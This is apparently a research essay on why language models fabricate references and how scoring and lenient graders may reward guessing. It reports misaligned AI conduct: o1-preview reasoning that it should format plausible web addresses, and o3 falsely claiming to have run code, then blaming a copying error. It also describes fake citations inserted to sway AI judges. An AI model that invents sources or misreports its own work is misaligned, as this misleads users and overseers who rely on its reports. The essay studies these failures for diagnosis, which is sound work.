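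Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their work, that their seen-once result may not explain invented references at all. They point out that publications usually get many mentions, in CVs, on web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. But models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that neural networks store publication titles much less reliably than databases do. The general theorem covers this case, because a poor model misjudges more items.

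This argument seems to hold for well-known papers, but not necessarily for the rest. Many papers attract little notice, and those who mention them often leave out details. A citation in running text may give only a surname and a year, so a paper that is mentioned ten times may have its page numbers printed only once.

Calibration also helps explain why a model would go beyond the papers it remembers. Someone who asks for five papers on a topic would be happy with five famous ones, but a base model imitates real reference lists, which include obscure papers. So it will produce references that look like obscure papers about as often as human authors cite real ones, whether or not it can recall any.

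### Regular form, arbitrary content

Models have little trouble formatting a reference. The references Zhao and colleagues collected stayed well formed even under the prompts that produced the fewest real papers. Getting the content right is harder because much of it follows no rule and a model writes it one piece at a time.

The probability a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each piece, given everything before it. If a model writing the DOI of a *BMJ* article is almost sure of everything except the last four digits, and remembers nothing about those, each digit has about a one in ten chance of being right, and the whole DOI has a chance of about one in 10,000. Yet at every step, only a digit fits. Nobody stops halfway through a DOI to write "I'm not sure", so the training text has no examples of doing that.

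Web addresses work the same way. Before it starts a link, a model can write that it has no source. The first few characters commit it to a complete address, whereas in a bibliographic entry it could leave a field blank. If it doesn't know the rest of the address, it can fill it in with a likely headline based on the topic.

Kalai and colleagues warn against giving this explanation too much weight. They note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that their theorem applies to any calibrated model of text, even one that doesn't write word by word. So commitment to earlier words can't be the root cause of the errors. It may still add to them, and it helps explain why a model finishes a reference when it doesn't know the rest.

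If commitment adds to the problem, giving a model a chance to reconsider should help. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft an answer, ask and answer a question that tests it, judge whether the two answers agree, and then answer or abstain. This cut factual hallucinations by 9.7% to 53.3%, depending on the model and dataset, while recall fell by 0.4% to 5.7%. The training also taught the models to abstain, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the extra step.

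The data from Chen and colleagues mostly fit a failure of memory. In all nine models, the share of correct titles fell as the number of references per request rose from 5 to 10 to 15, with Mistral Small dropping from 52.7% to 34.1%. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list, as if the models started with the papers they could reproduce most reliably and then ran out. Xu and colleagues saw no steady change between 10 and 30 references, perhaps because most models had already run out by the tenth. Citation style made no measurable difference.

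Somewhat unexpectedly, models got authors wrong more often than any other field, including DOIs, with at most 13.3% correct at 15 references per request. This may be because a list of names gives a model several chances to fail. A model that recalled each name correctly 60% of the time would get all four authors on a paper right only 13% of the time. The DOI scores may also be too high. Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, which is strange if a correct DOI has to belong to the paper named. The checker looks up the DOI first, so a working DOI from a different paper may have passed.

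### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for signs of invention in a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether a field in a reference was wrong. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong field as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

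Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the citation field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. A probe that could detect invented authors was almost useless for detecting invented titles. If the model had a general internal signal for making things up, these probes should have found it, but they didn't. The probes also read each field after the model had written it, so they don't show that the information was there beforehand. A probe might even succeed by learning which names are famous.

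The researchers then searched the model's 1.77 million candidate neurons, small units in each layer, for those whose activity best predicted errors. They found between 30 and 224 for each field. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they had the model write new references with the neurons amplified fourfold or switched off. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of random neurons. The table shows the share of correct entries in each field when they changed the neurons for that field.

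| Field | Neurons | Unchanged | Amplified fourfold | Switched off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every field less accurate, which Chen and colleagues take as the clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. But they didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, and amplifying the title neurons also left no author fields correct, so amplification may have damaged the model's recall in general. Switching neurons off improved titles and authors but not years or venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six more correct entries. The experiment suggests that errors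 in different fields have partly separate causes, but it doesn't offer a reliable way to remove them.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers examined what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They looked at "features", patterns of internal activity that they could match to a concept. In a conversation with a user, features for being unable to answer were active by default. Features for familiar people and things suppressed them, which allowed the model to answer.

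This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the person's papers are not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy didn't write that famous paper, so the citation was corrupted rather than fabricated. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper. The model eventually declined to answer about Karpathy when the researchers weakened the familiarity features, and it made up an answer about Batson when they activated such features.

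The study covers one small model and a handful of prompts, and the changes had to be large to have an effect. Still, it gives a plausible account of how a model could invent a reference without any sign that it didn't have one. When the researchers used the model as a plain text predictor, it completed a sentence about an unknown person's sport with a guess, but in a conversation it declined to answer. The model originally guessed, and post-training added a check that sometimes fails. How easily the check fails would depend on what post-training rewarded.

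### Can models recognise their own inventions?

An invented reference is an error if the model can't distinguish it from a real one, but if the model can, something else must explain why it gave the reference anyway.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this by questioning models about their own references. They had six models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then searched Bing for every title. The share with no match ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and their judgments matched the Bing results on at least 99.

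The researchers then asked each model about its titles without letting it search. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the reference existed and counted the yes answers. In the indirect method, they asked who wrote it in three separate sessions, then used the model to compare the answers. The indirect method came from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. If a model learned about a paper in training, its answers should name the same authors each time, but invented authors are likely to change.

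Both methods worked well for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.887 for the best direct question and 0.878 for the indirect method. Combining the methods worked even better. The indirect method worked better than the direct one for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Neither method worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

The indirect method can fail when an invented title suggests who wrote it. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and three times out of three credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method also wrongly classifies a real title as invented if the model recognises the title but doesn't remember who wrote it. Direct questions tended to fail on titles that sounded likely, such as a survey of a topic that has no survey.

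Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models may invent references more because of how they generate text than because of what they have learned, since the same model can often flag an invented reference afterwards. This fits the commitment account, but a model that does well under questioning hasn't necessarily used the same information while writing. It may also succeed partly by judging the title, since a bland title is more likely to be fake whoever wrote it.

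For newer models, the best evidence comes from short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues (2026) asked four models 4,326 such questions. They then had each model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong answers, before → after the check | Right answers, before → after the check |
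|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

For three of the models, this check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but also between a seventh and a quarter of the right ones. It removed only a third of Claude's wrong answers, but Claude had already declined about a third of the questions and may have screened out the guesses that were easiest to catch. The models evidently had usable information about which answers were guesses, and they answered anyway. Similarly, Naser found that the references a model repeats across runs are mostly real.

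Models repeat some errors consistently, though. *Verify when Uncertain*, a 2025 study of hallucination detection, confirms that a model's answers agree less when it is hallucinating. But it also finds that adding a second model's answers improves detection, even if the second model is weaker. Comparing a model's answers only with each other therefore misses some errors, as it did with Hillier and Lieberman. In those cases the model may have had no sign that anything was wrong.

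Two other tests are relevant to the question but don't settle it. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, a November 2025 study, five models wrote true and false statements about films and books and later had to tell which were which. Each model was nearly always among the two best at sorting its own statements, though none was perfect. But the models had written the falsehoods on purpose, which is different from inventing a reference in reply to an ordinary request. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, has current models judge references without tools. Some of the fake references came from ChatGPT, so models from other companies that spot them aren't recognising their own inventions.

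Models can recognise many of their invented references but not all, and larger models seem better at it. That doesn't prove that anyone rewarded them for inventing references. A model may have information that a reference is invented but fail to use it while writing, or a prompt may demand ten references without allowing the model to decline. People dispute whether OpenAI's o1-preview had such information available when it made up links.

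Models can partly recognise which references they have invented, so the inventions that remain after training are better evidence about grading. A grader that penalised inventions could have taught models to leave out the references they were least sure of.

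## How could scoring teach a model to invent references?

Scoring could teach a model to invent references in two ways. An accurate grader may give no credit for abstaining, or a lenient grader may accept whatever looks right. Developers can fix the first problem by penalizing wrong answers. A penalty helps much less with the second, because it applies only to invented references that the grader catches.

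### Guessing on a fair exam

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, which is better than leaving it blank. More generally, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, some response has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice.

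OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, the source of the short factual questions in the previous section, show how this affects a ranking.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy than the newer model, even though it made almost three times as many errors. For every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more and got two more right. If both models had about the same knowledge, only 4% of those extra guesses were right, but they still raised its score.

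Claude Opus 4.5 gives a cleaner example because the comparison involves only one model. With no instructions about scoring, it declined about a third of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers counted and that it should make its best guess, its share of right answers rose from 37% to 46%. GPT-5, which had rarely declined, gained only one percentage point from the same instruction.

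Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Benchmark scores are not training rewards, and OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary of the work that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But developers consult these scores when they choose training data, algorithms and the model to release. At each choice, they may favor a version that guesses more, even if no training run ever rewarded a guess.

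The argument also applies directly to reinforcement learning when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Companies have published little about whether they train on factual questions this way or what score they give for abstaining.

References fit this account less well than birthdays do. A model that half remembers a paper may guess the rest correctly fairly often, but a reference made up from nothing will almost never match a real paper. Suppose one such guess in 1,000 succeeds and training samples 16 answers to each prompt. For about 98% of prompts, all 16 guesses will fail, so training will have no successful guess to reinforce. Guessing still has the highest expected score, but the model would hardly ever get the chance to learn that from references alone. It would have to learn to guess on easier questions and then do the same with references.

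### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

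With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. Giving a reference that has only a one in five chance of being real has an expected score of −2.2.

A developer can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model then scores higher on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

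Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. They want each question to state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and the main benchmarks to adopt this instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher can depend on the penalty the testers chose. If the question states it, a single model can guess only when wrong answers aren't penalised.

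They tried this on the four models whose self-checks the previous section described. Telling the models that abstaining earned half credit, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers, raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models could hold back some of their bad guesses when told that the scoring rewarded abstaining. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still guessed too often, scoring below zero when declining every question would have scored zero.

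This experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training. It also used each company's default settings, so it doesn't compare the models fairly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so in ordinary use a model has to use the threshold it learned in training.

### When the grader can't check

In practice, the grader often doesn't have the right answer, although this section has assumed so far that it does. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade four of the ten benchmarks they examined, so wrong answers may sometimes pass. One of those four, WildBench, is the only one of the ten that gives any credit for "I don't know", but its instructions suggest that this response may score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations.

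A small model, which is only an illustration, covers both kinds of grader. A language model can either write a reference or abstain:

- A real reference earns 1.
- Abstaining earns a.
- The grader catches an invented reference with probability q, and the invention then costs c.
- An invented reference that the grader misses earns 1, just like a real one.

If the reference has probability p of being real, the expected reward for writing it is

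p + (1 − p) × [(1 − q) − qc] = 1 − (1 − p)q(1 + c).

Writing beats abstaining when this is greater than a, which means when

q < (1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 + c)].

Suppose that the reference has a 20% chance of being real (p = 0.2) and that abstaining earns 0.3.

| Share of inventions caught (q) | Reward for writing, no penalty (c = 0) | Reward for writing, penalty of 1 (c = 1) | Reward for abstaining |
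|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.4375 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.875 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.30 |

Without a penalty, writing the reference scores better on average than abstaining if the grader catches fewer than 87.5% of inventions. A penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 43.75%. Even a model with no knowledge (p = 0) scores better on average by inventing a reference than by abstaining if there is no penalty and the grader catches fewer than 70% of inventions.

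The exam is the special case in which the grader catches every error, abstaining earns nothing and errors carry no penalty (q = 1, a = 0, c = 0). The expected reward for guessing is then p, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Setting c to t/(1 − t) instead gives the penalty rule.

At the other extreme, when q = 0, a reference scores 1 whether or not it exists, and the penalty has no effect because the formula multiplies it by q. If the grader catches one invented reference in ten, a penalty can discourage invention, but in this example it must be larger than 7.75. Developers with a weak grader would probably do better to give it a search tool than to raise the penalty.

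When the grader checks whether each cited paper exists, training favours the model's best guess at a real one. If the grader goes by appearance, the model can also earn more reward by making invented references harder to catch, for example by naming a familiar journal and authors who work in the field. The grader may therefore catch a smaller share of them as training goes on.

Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar, quoted in Willison (2026), write that a model trained against a reward model sometimes learns to produce answers that score well without being good, because good answers can be hard to produce. A model without search may be unable to produce a real reference on an obscure subject.

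Among other simplifications, the illustration treats each reference separately, although graders usually score whole answers. It also ignores that graders wrongly reject real papers. A checker that does this because its database lacks them would push a model towards citing famous papers or nothing at all. Developers don't publish q, the most important number in the illustration.

### Demski and Sahil's explanation for o1

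In 2024 Abram Demski, a researcher in AI safety, published a hypothesis about why o1-preview made up links. Demski credited it to Sahil, who had suggested it in a discussion of OpenAI's report on the model. In one reasoning trace from that report, on brownie recipes, o1-preview noted that it couldn't retrieve web addresses and should format plausible ones. The hypothesis makes five assumptions about how OpenAI trained o1:

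1. Much of the training data was synthetic, meaning that AI models had written it.
2. Some of this data contained invented links.
3. An AI grader scored answers by how good they looked, and it couldn't open links.
4. The grader saw the answer but not the reasoning trace.
5. No other part of the training penalised invented links.

Under these conditions, o1 would earn reward for plausible answers whether or not they were correct. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen any reasoning that exploited this, including explicit plans to write links that only looked right.

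The second assumption gives the model examples to imitate, but the hypothesis could hold without it. Base models already invent references, so reinforcement learning would have had that behavior to strengthen anyway.

The third and fourth assumptions keep q low. A grader that can't search might still catch an invented link if it could read a trace in which the model planned to invent it. Demski thought the fourth assumption fitted OpenAI's statement that it did no safety training on o1's traces. The statement gives the assumption some support, but a company can leave traces out of safety training and still show them to a grader for another purpose.

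The argument depends most on the fifth assumption, which is also the hardest to check from outside OpenAI. The company could have used several graders, and a few human raters who clicked on links might have been enough to stop invention from raising the score. The assumption is also stronger than it needs to be. Other graders could have penalised some invented links, as long as they did so too rarely or too lightly to cancel the reward from the grader that let them pass. This weaker version is more plausible but harder to refute.

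Demski drew two predictions from the hypothesis:

- In other areas where the grader couldn't distinguish a correct answer from one that looked correct, o1's traces should also work towards something other than what the model takes the user to want. For links, Demski had already asked o1-preview what users expect, and it replied that they generally expect valid ones.
- In advanced mathematics, the traces might contain explicit plans to include false but plausible steps.

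As weak support, Demski reported two conversations in which o1 was asked to prove a statement and its opposite, and supplied a "proof" each time. At least one proof in each pair had to be wrong, but a model that reasons badly or goes along with whatever the user asks would do the same. The prediction is about what the traces contain, and OpenAI showed users only summaries of them.

### Claims about work the grader can't see

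The first prediction should also cover a model's statements about what it did. A grader that sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model ran a program or just wrote that it had, and it may give a higher score to an answer that mentions a test.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, a successor to o1, often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so in the tests. In one conversation, it gave the user a number it said it had tested and found to be prime. The number wasn't prime, and when the user objected, the model blamed a copying error. In another, it claimed to have done calculations on its own laptop. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did.

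Claims to have run code make it easier to tell the two mechanisms apart than references do. A reference written from memory has some chance of being real, so an accurate grader will sometimes reward the guess. But when a model has no way to run code, its claim to have run some is always false, so only a grader that doesn't check the claim could reward the claim itself.

The result therefore agrees with the prediction, but other explanations can account for it too. Programmers who answer questions online own laptops and run code on them, so a model that imitates their answers will make the same claims even if training never rewarded them. Some of o3's inventions also seem unlikely to have raised its score, such as the particular make of laptop it mentioned.

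Transluce also suggested that training on final answers may encourage blind guessing. Another cause it suggested is that OpenAI's system removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. When the user asks how the model got an answer, the model has no record of how it did and may make up a plausible story. This could explain some of the excuses, but not a false claim in the first reply.

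The gap between the reasoning models and the GPT models is better evidence for the reward explanation, because both learned from human text but the reasoning models had more reinforcement learning. But they also differ in other ways. Transluce also couldn't read o3's full traces, so it couldn't tell whether the model planned its false claims, and such planning is the most distinctive part of the hypothesis.

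Halstead and Westover come closer to testing whether such claims follow the reward. They consider a user who asks a model to reason in a particular way, such as by working through a prime factorisation program step by step. If the model doesn't do this, it can admit that, or it can give an answer and falsely claim to have followed the instructions. All else being equal, a reward model that can't see the reasoning trace should score the false claim higher.

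A model that skipped the requested steps and got the wrong factors would probably score better by admitting that it skipped them than by claiming to have done them. The false claim helps its score when the answer matches what the steps would have produced. Halstead and Westover therefore added a comment to the prompt that the number was prime, so the model could easily give the right answer without doing the work. OpenAI's o3-mini then made the false claim more often.

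Simple imitation of programmers doesn't obviously predict that change. But the comment also gave o3-mini less reason to do the steps, so it may have skipped more work and had more to misreport. A stronger test would count false claims only among answers where the model skipped the work. It would also train otherwise identical models, some with graders that can see the trace and some with graders that can't.

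### How often current models guess

Guessing is still common in some of the strongest models and rare in others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. When it launched the test in November 2025, the firm made much the same argument as Kalai and colleagues about tests that don't penalise wrong answers (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

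The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model and effort setting | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |

The name is misleading, because GPT-6.2 Astra did not get 59% of its answers wrong. The firm's page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as

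wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get fully right, so it leaves out right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so its 59% applies to a smaller set of questions than it would for a less accurate model.

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. Together with the rates above, these scores imply that Opus got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus would rank higher on accuracy alone, but Carbon ranks higher when wrong answers lower the score.

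A model can have a low rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By the definition of the rate, it must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right.

It's tempting to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic rewarded guessing and Google penalised it. The rates can't show that, because two models can learn the same rule perfectly and still get opposite rates. Suppose that training taught both to answer only when they are more than 50% sure, and that each faces 100 questions:

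- One model is certain of 40 answers and 60% sure of the other 60. It answers everything and gets 76 right and 24 wrong. All the questions it missed are wrong answers, so its rate is 100%.
- The other is certain of 76 answers and has no idea about the remaining 24. It declines those, so its rate is 0%.

Both got 76 questions right and both followed the rule. They differ only in how their knowledge is distributed. Real models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and an overconfident model will guess too often even if its training penalised errors heavily.

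A company could also have reached a low rate by penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning, training the model on examples of declining, or adding a self-check before each answer. An outside test measures only the combined effect. The 4% for Gemini 4 Argon does show that a model near the top of the field can avoid nearly all wrong guesses on such questions, so a capable model need not have a high rate.

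Other figures called hallucination rates may measure something else. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. The gap between either figure and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely due to a different test than to the newer model being that much worse.

At least one prominent scoreboard, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, now gives models some credit for declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Its nine tests include AA-Omniscience, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. The incentive is mild, however, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached second place on the index while guessing on more than half of the questions it couldn't get right.

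AA-Omniscience also has an answer key, so it is mainly evidence about how models guess when their answers are checked. It doesn't include requests for sources. A model that declines to guess a date might still supply ten references when a user asks for ten, particularly if its training penalised wrong dates but nobody looked up the references.

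## Do graders and readers let invented references pass?

The lenient-grader explanation works only if graders miss most invented references. Companies don't publish how often their graders catch one, but researchers have published tests of similar graders, both language models that score answers (usually called judges) and people who choose between answers. Scientific papers provide another test of people, because authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to catch an invented reference before publication.

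A grader could overlook an invented reference, or it could prefer the answer that contains one. When a user has asked for sources, overlooking the invention is enough for the grader to reward it, because an answer with ten credible references seems to do what the user wanted, unlike an answer with none.

### Judges shown a fake reference

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fabricated citations could make judges less accurate. Ye, Wang and colleagues followed this up in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They gave six judges 150 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better, then had a language model add a fake citation to one of the answers and asked again. In one example, an answer wrongly states that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites a made-up 2018 book on comparing decimals.

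Judges sometimes change their verdict even when nothing else has changed, so the researchers also repeated the comparison without the citation.

| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict with a fake citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
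| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

With only 150 pairs, the last two differences could be chance, but the first three are too large for that. Fake web addresses changed fewer verdicts than fake books or fake quotations. The test's main weakness is that it counts changed verdicts without separating those that favoured the answer with the citation from those that went against it. In one case study, a judge openly preferred an answer because of its citations, which were fake, but one case doesn't show how common that was.

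Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested GPT-4o and four newer judges, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They attached false claims of authority to wrong answers and measured how often the judge still picked the right one. On multiple-choice questions with ten options, average accuracy fell in all four subjects: from 61% to 47% in mathematics, 55% to 39% in chemistry, 68% to 51% in history and 77% to 66% in psychology. DeepSeek-R1 lost only three points in mathematics, where it started at 94%, but 17 in history, where it started at 69%. This suggests that false claims of authority sway a judge less in subjects where it is already accurate.

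The individual figures are noisy. One judge's accuracy in mathematics before any tampering was 37% in one of the paper's experiments and 57% in another. But accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of judge and subject, which is hard to explain as noise.

The same trick had almost no effect on pairs of answers that people had ranked by preference. Average accuracy changed by −1 to +8 points, so the false authority gave the worse answer no advantage. Judges changed their verdicts in 8% to 14% of cases, about as often as Ye and colleagues' judges did when the same test was simply repeated. The two studies used largely the same preference data, but GPT-4o, the only judge in both, changed about 9% of its verdicts here and 21% in the earlier test. The wording of the fake sources may explain the difference.

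A July 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score single answers from 1 to 10, then inserted a plausible academic citation into each answer. When the judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the average change on nine sets of questions ranged from −0.16 to +0.21 points, with a mean of about +0.02. The largest gain was on questions about biomedical research. Adding a line saying the answer had been carefully revised raised scores by 0.41 to 1.15 points, so this judge was easy to influence in other ways.

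These tests are only weak evidence that judges like fake references, but better evidence that judges don't mind them. On average, judges did not mark down Llama-3.1-8B's answers for a made-up citation, although a strict grader would have.

But these experiments used ordinary questions, such as school mathematics, that don't call for sources. When a user asks for five papers on a topic, the references are the answer, and a judge that can't check them has to compare an apparently complete answer with an incomplete one or a refusal. Invented references could affect the score much more in that case. A simple experiment could test this by giving a judge the same request for sources with real references, invented references and an honest refusal, and comparing the three scores.

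### What judges can detect

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, come closer to this by damaging references in answers that already had them. They took 169 pairs of answers to scientific questions and changed one reference list in each pair, leaving the rest of the answer alone. Four open models acted as judges, and none could look up a source. The developers of one of them, Skywork-Critic, had trained it specifically to supply rewards.

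Scrambling the words in every title or giving every reference a wrong year lowered the judges' preference for the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping links among the references, so that each title had another paper's link, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two judges.

So the judges did react to references that looked wrong, but the ones a model invents usually look normal. The swapped addresses are the closest match to those, since every title and link still looked normal and only a lookup would have exposed the fault. The judges' reactions to the years also suggest that they were going by appearance. All four penalised random past years more than future ones, even though a paper from the future is impossible, possibly because a random past year can make a source look decades out of date.

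Giving the judge the source helps but doesn't solve the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that judges accept claims that go beyond the passage they were given. That evidence concerns unsupported citations, though, and a judge with a search tool should do better on fabricated ones.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check references. The model caught 78% of 73 references labelled as fabricated, but only one person did the labelling, and the sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 86%. The model's access to search results also got worse partway through the study, which made it more likely to call real works fabricated. A company using such a model to judge references in training would have to watch for the same problem.

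In the previous section's illustration, a grader with no penalty for inventions had to catch 87.5% of them before abstaining scored as well as writing the reference. With a judge that catches 78%, writing the reference would score 0.38 on average, against 0.3 for abstaining. A penalty of one point for each invention caught would lower that 0.38 to −0.25, well below the score for abstaining. A developer could therefore discourage invention by adding a penalty, even if a search-equipped judge missed one fake in five, provided that the judge checked every reference.

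### What people prefer

The largest study of how people respond to citations uses votes from Search Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models with web search and pick the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. They estimated what people valued with a model of this form:

log-odds that answer A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β × (A's citations − B's citations).

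The difference in the number of citations is on a standardised scale, and its coefficient β was 0.209. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit ahead in citations wins about 55% of contests between otherwise equal models.

The researchers then had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. The number of supporting citations had a β of 0.285, and the number of irrelevant citations had a β of 0.273. Either effect would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. People seem to have given credit for the presence of a source without checking what it said.

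This study is good evidence about unsupported citations but weaker evidence about fabricated ones. The irrelevant pages were real, and a voter had to open and read them to discover the problem, whereas a voter can discover a dead link with one click. The study is also correlational, so a model that cites more may have searched more and written a better answer for that reason. The language model that judged support will also have made some mistakes.

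Experts behave differently. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited sources. For each standard deviation by which an answer led in number of citations, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. For each standard deviation in diversity, it rose by 1.8 points. Diversity here is the entropy of the list:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites the same four sources three times each, its diversity is still 2 but its citation count has tripled. So the researchers mostly disliked repetition, which is compatible with Search Arena's finding that people like more sources.

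In the smaller set of 169 comparisons, 31 annotators with or working towards doctorates also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Such answers lost about 10 points for each standard deviation of mismatch, while the four AI judges showed no comparable reaction. So people who know a subject and can see the sources notice some faults even when nobody has told them to look. They may still miss a reference whose only fault is that it doesn't exist, because its citation can match the list.

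A company's paid raters could fall anywhere between these groups, depending on their expertise and instructions. Hou and colleagues note that instructions for collecting preferences often leave the criteria vague, and they recommend explicit rules for judging citations.

### Invented references in published papers

People in scientific publishing have more reason to care whether references are real. Authors put their names on their papers, and reviewers and editors read them before publication. Two large audits from May 2026 show that invented references still get through.

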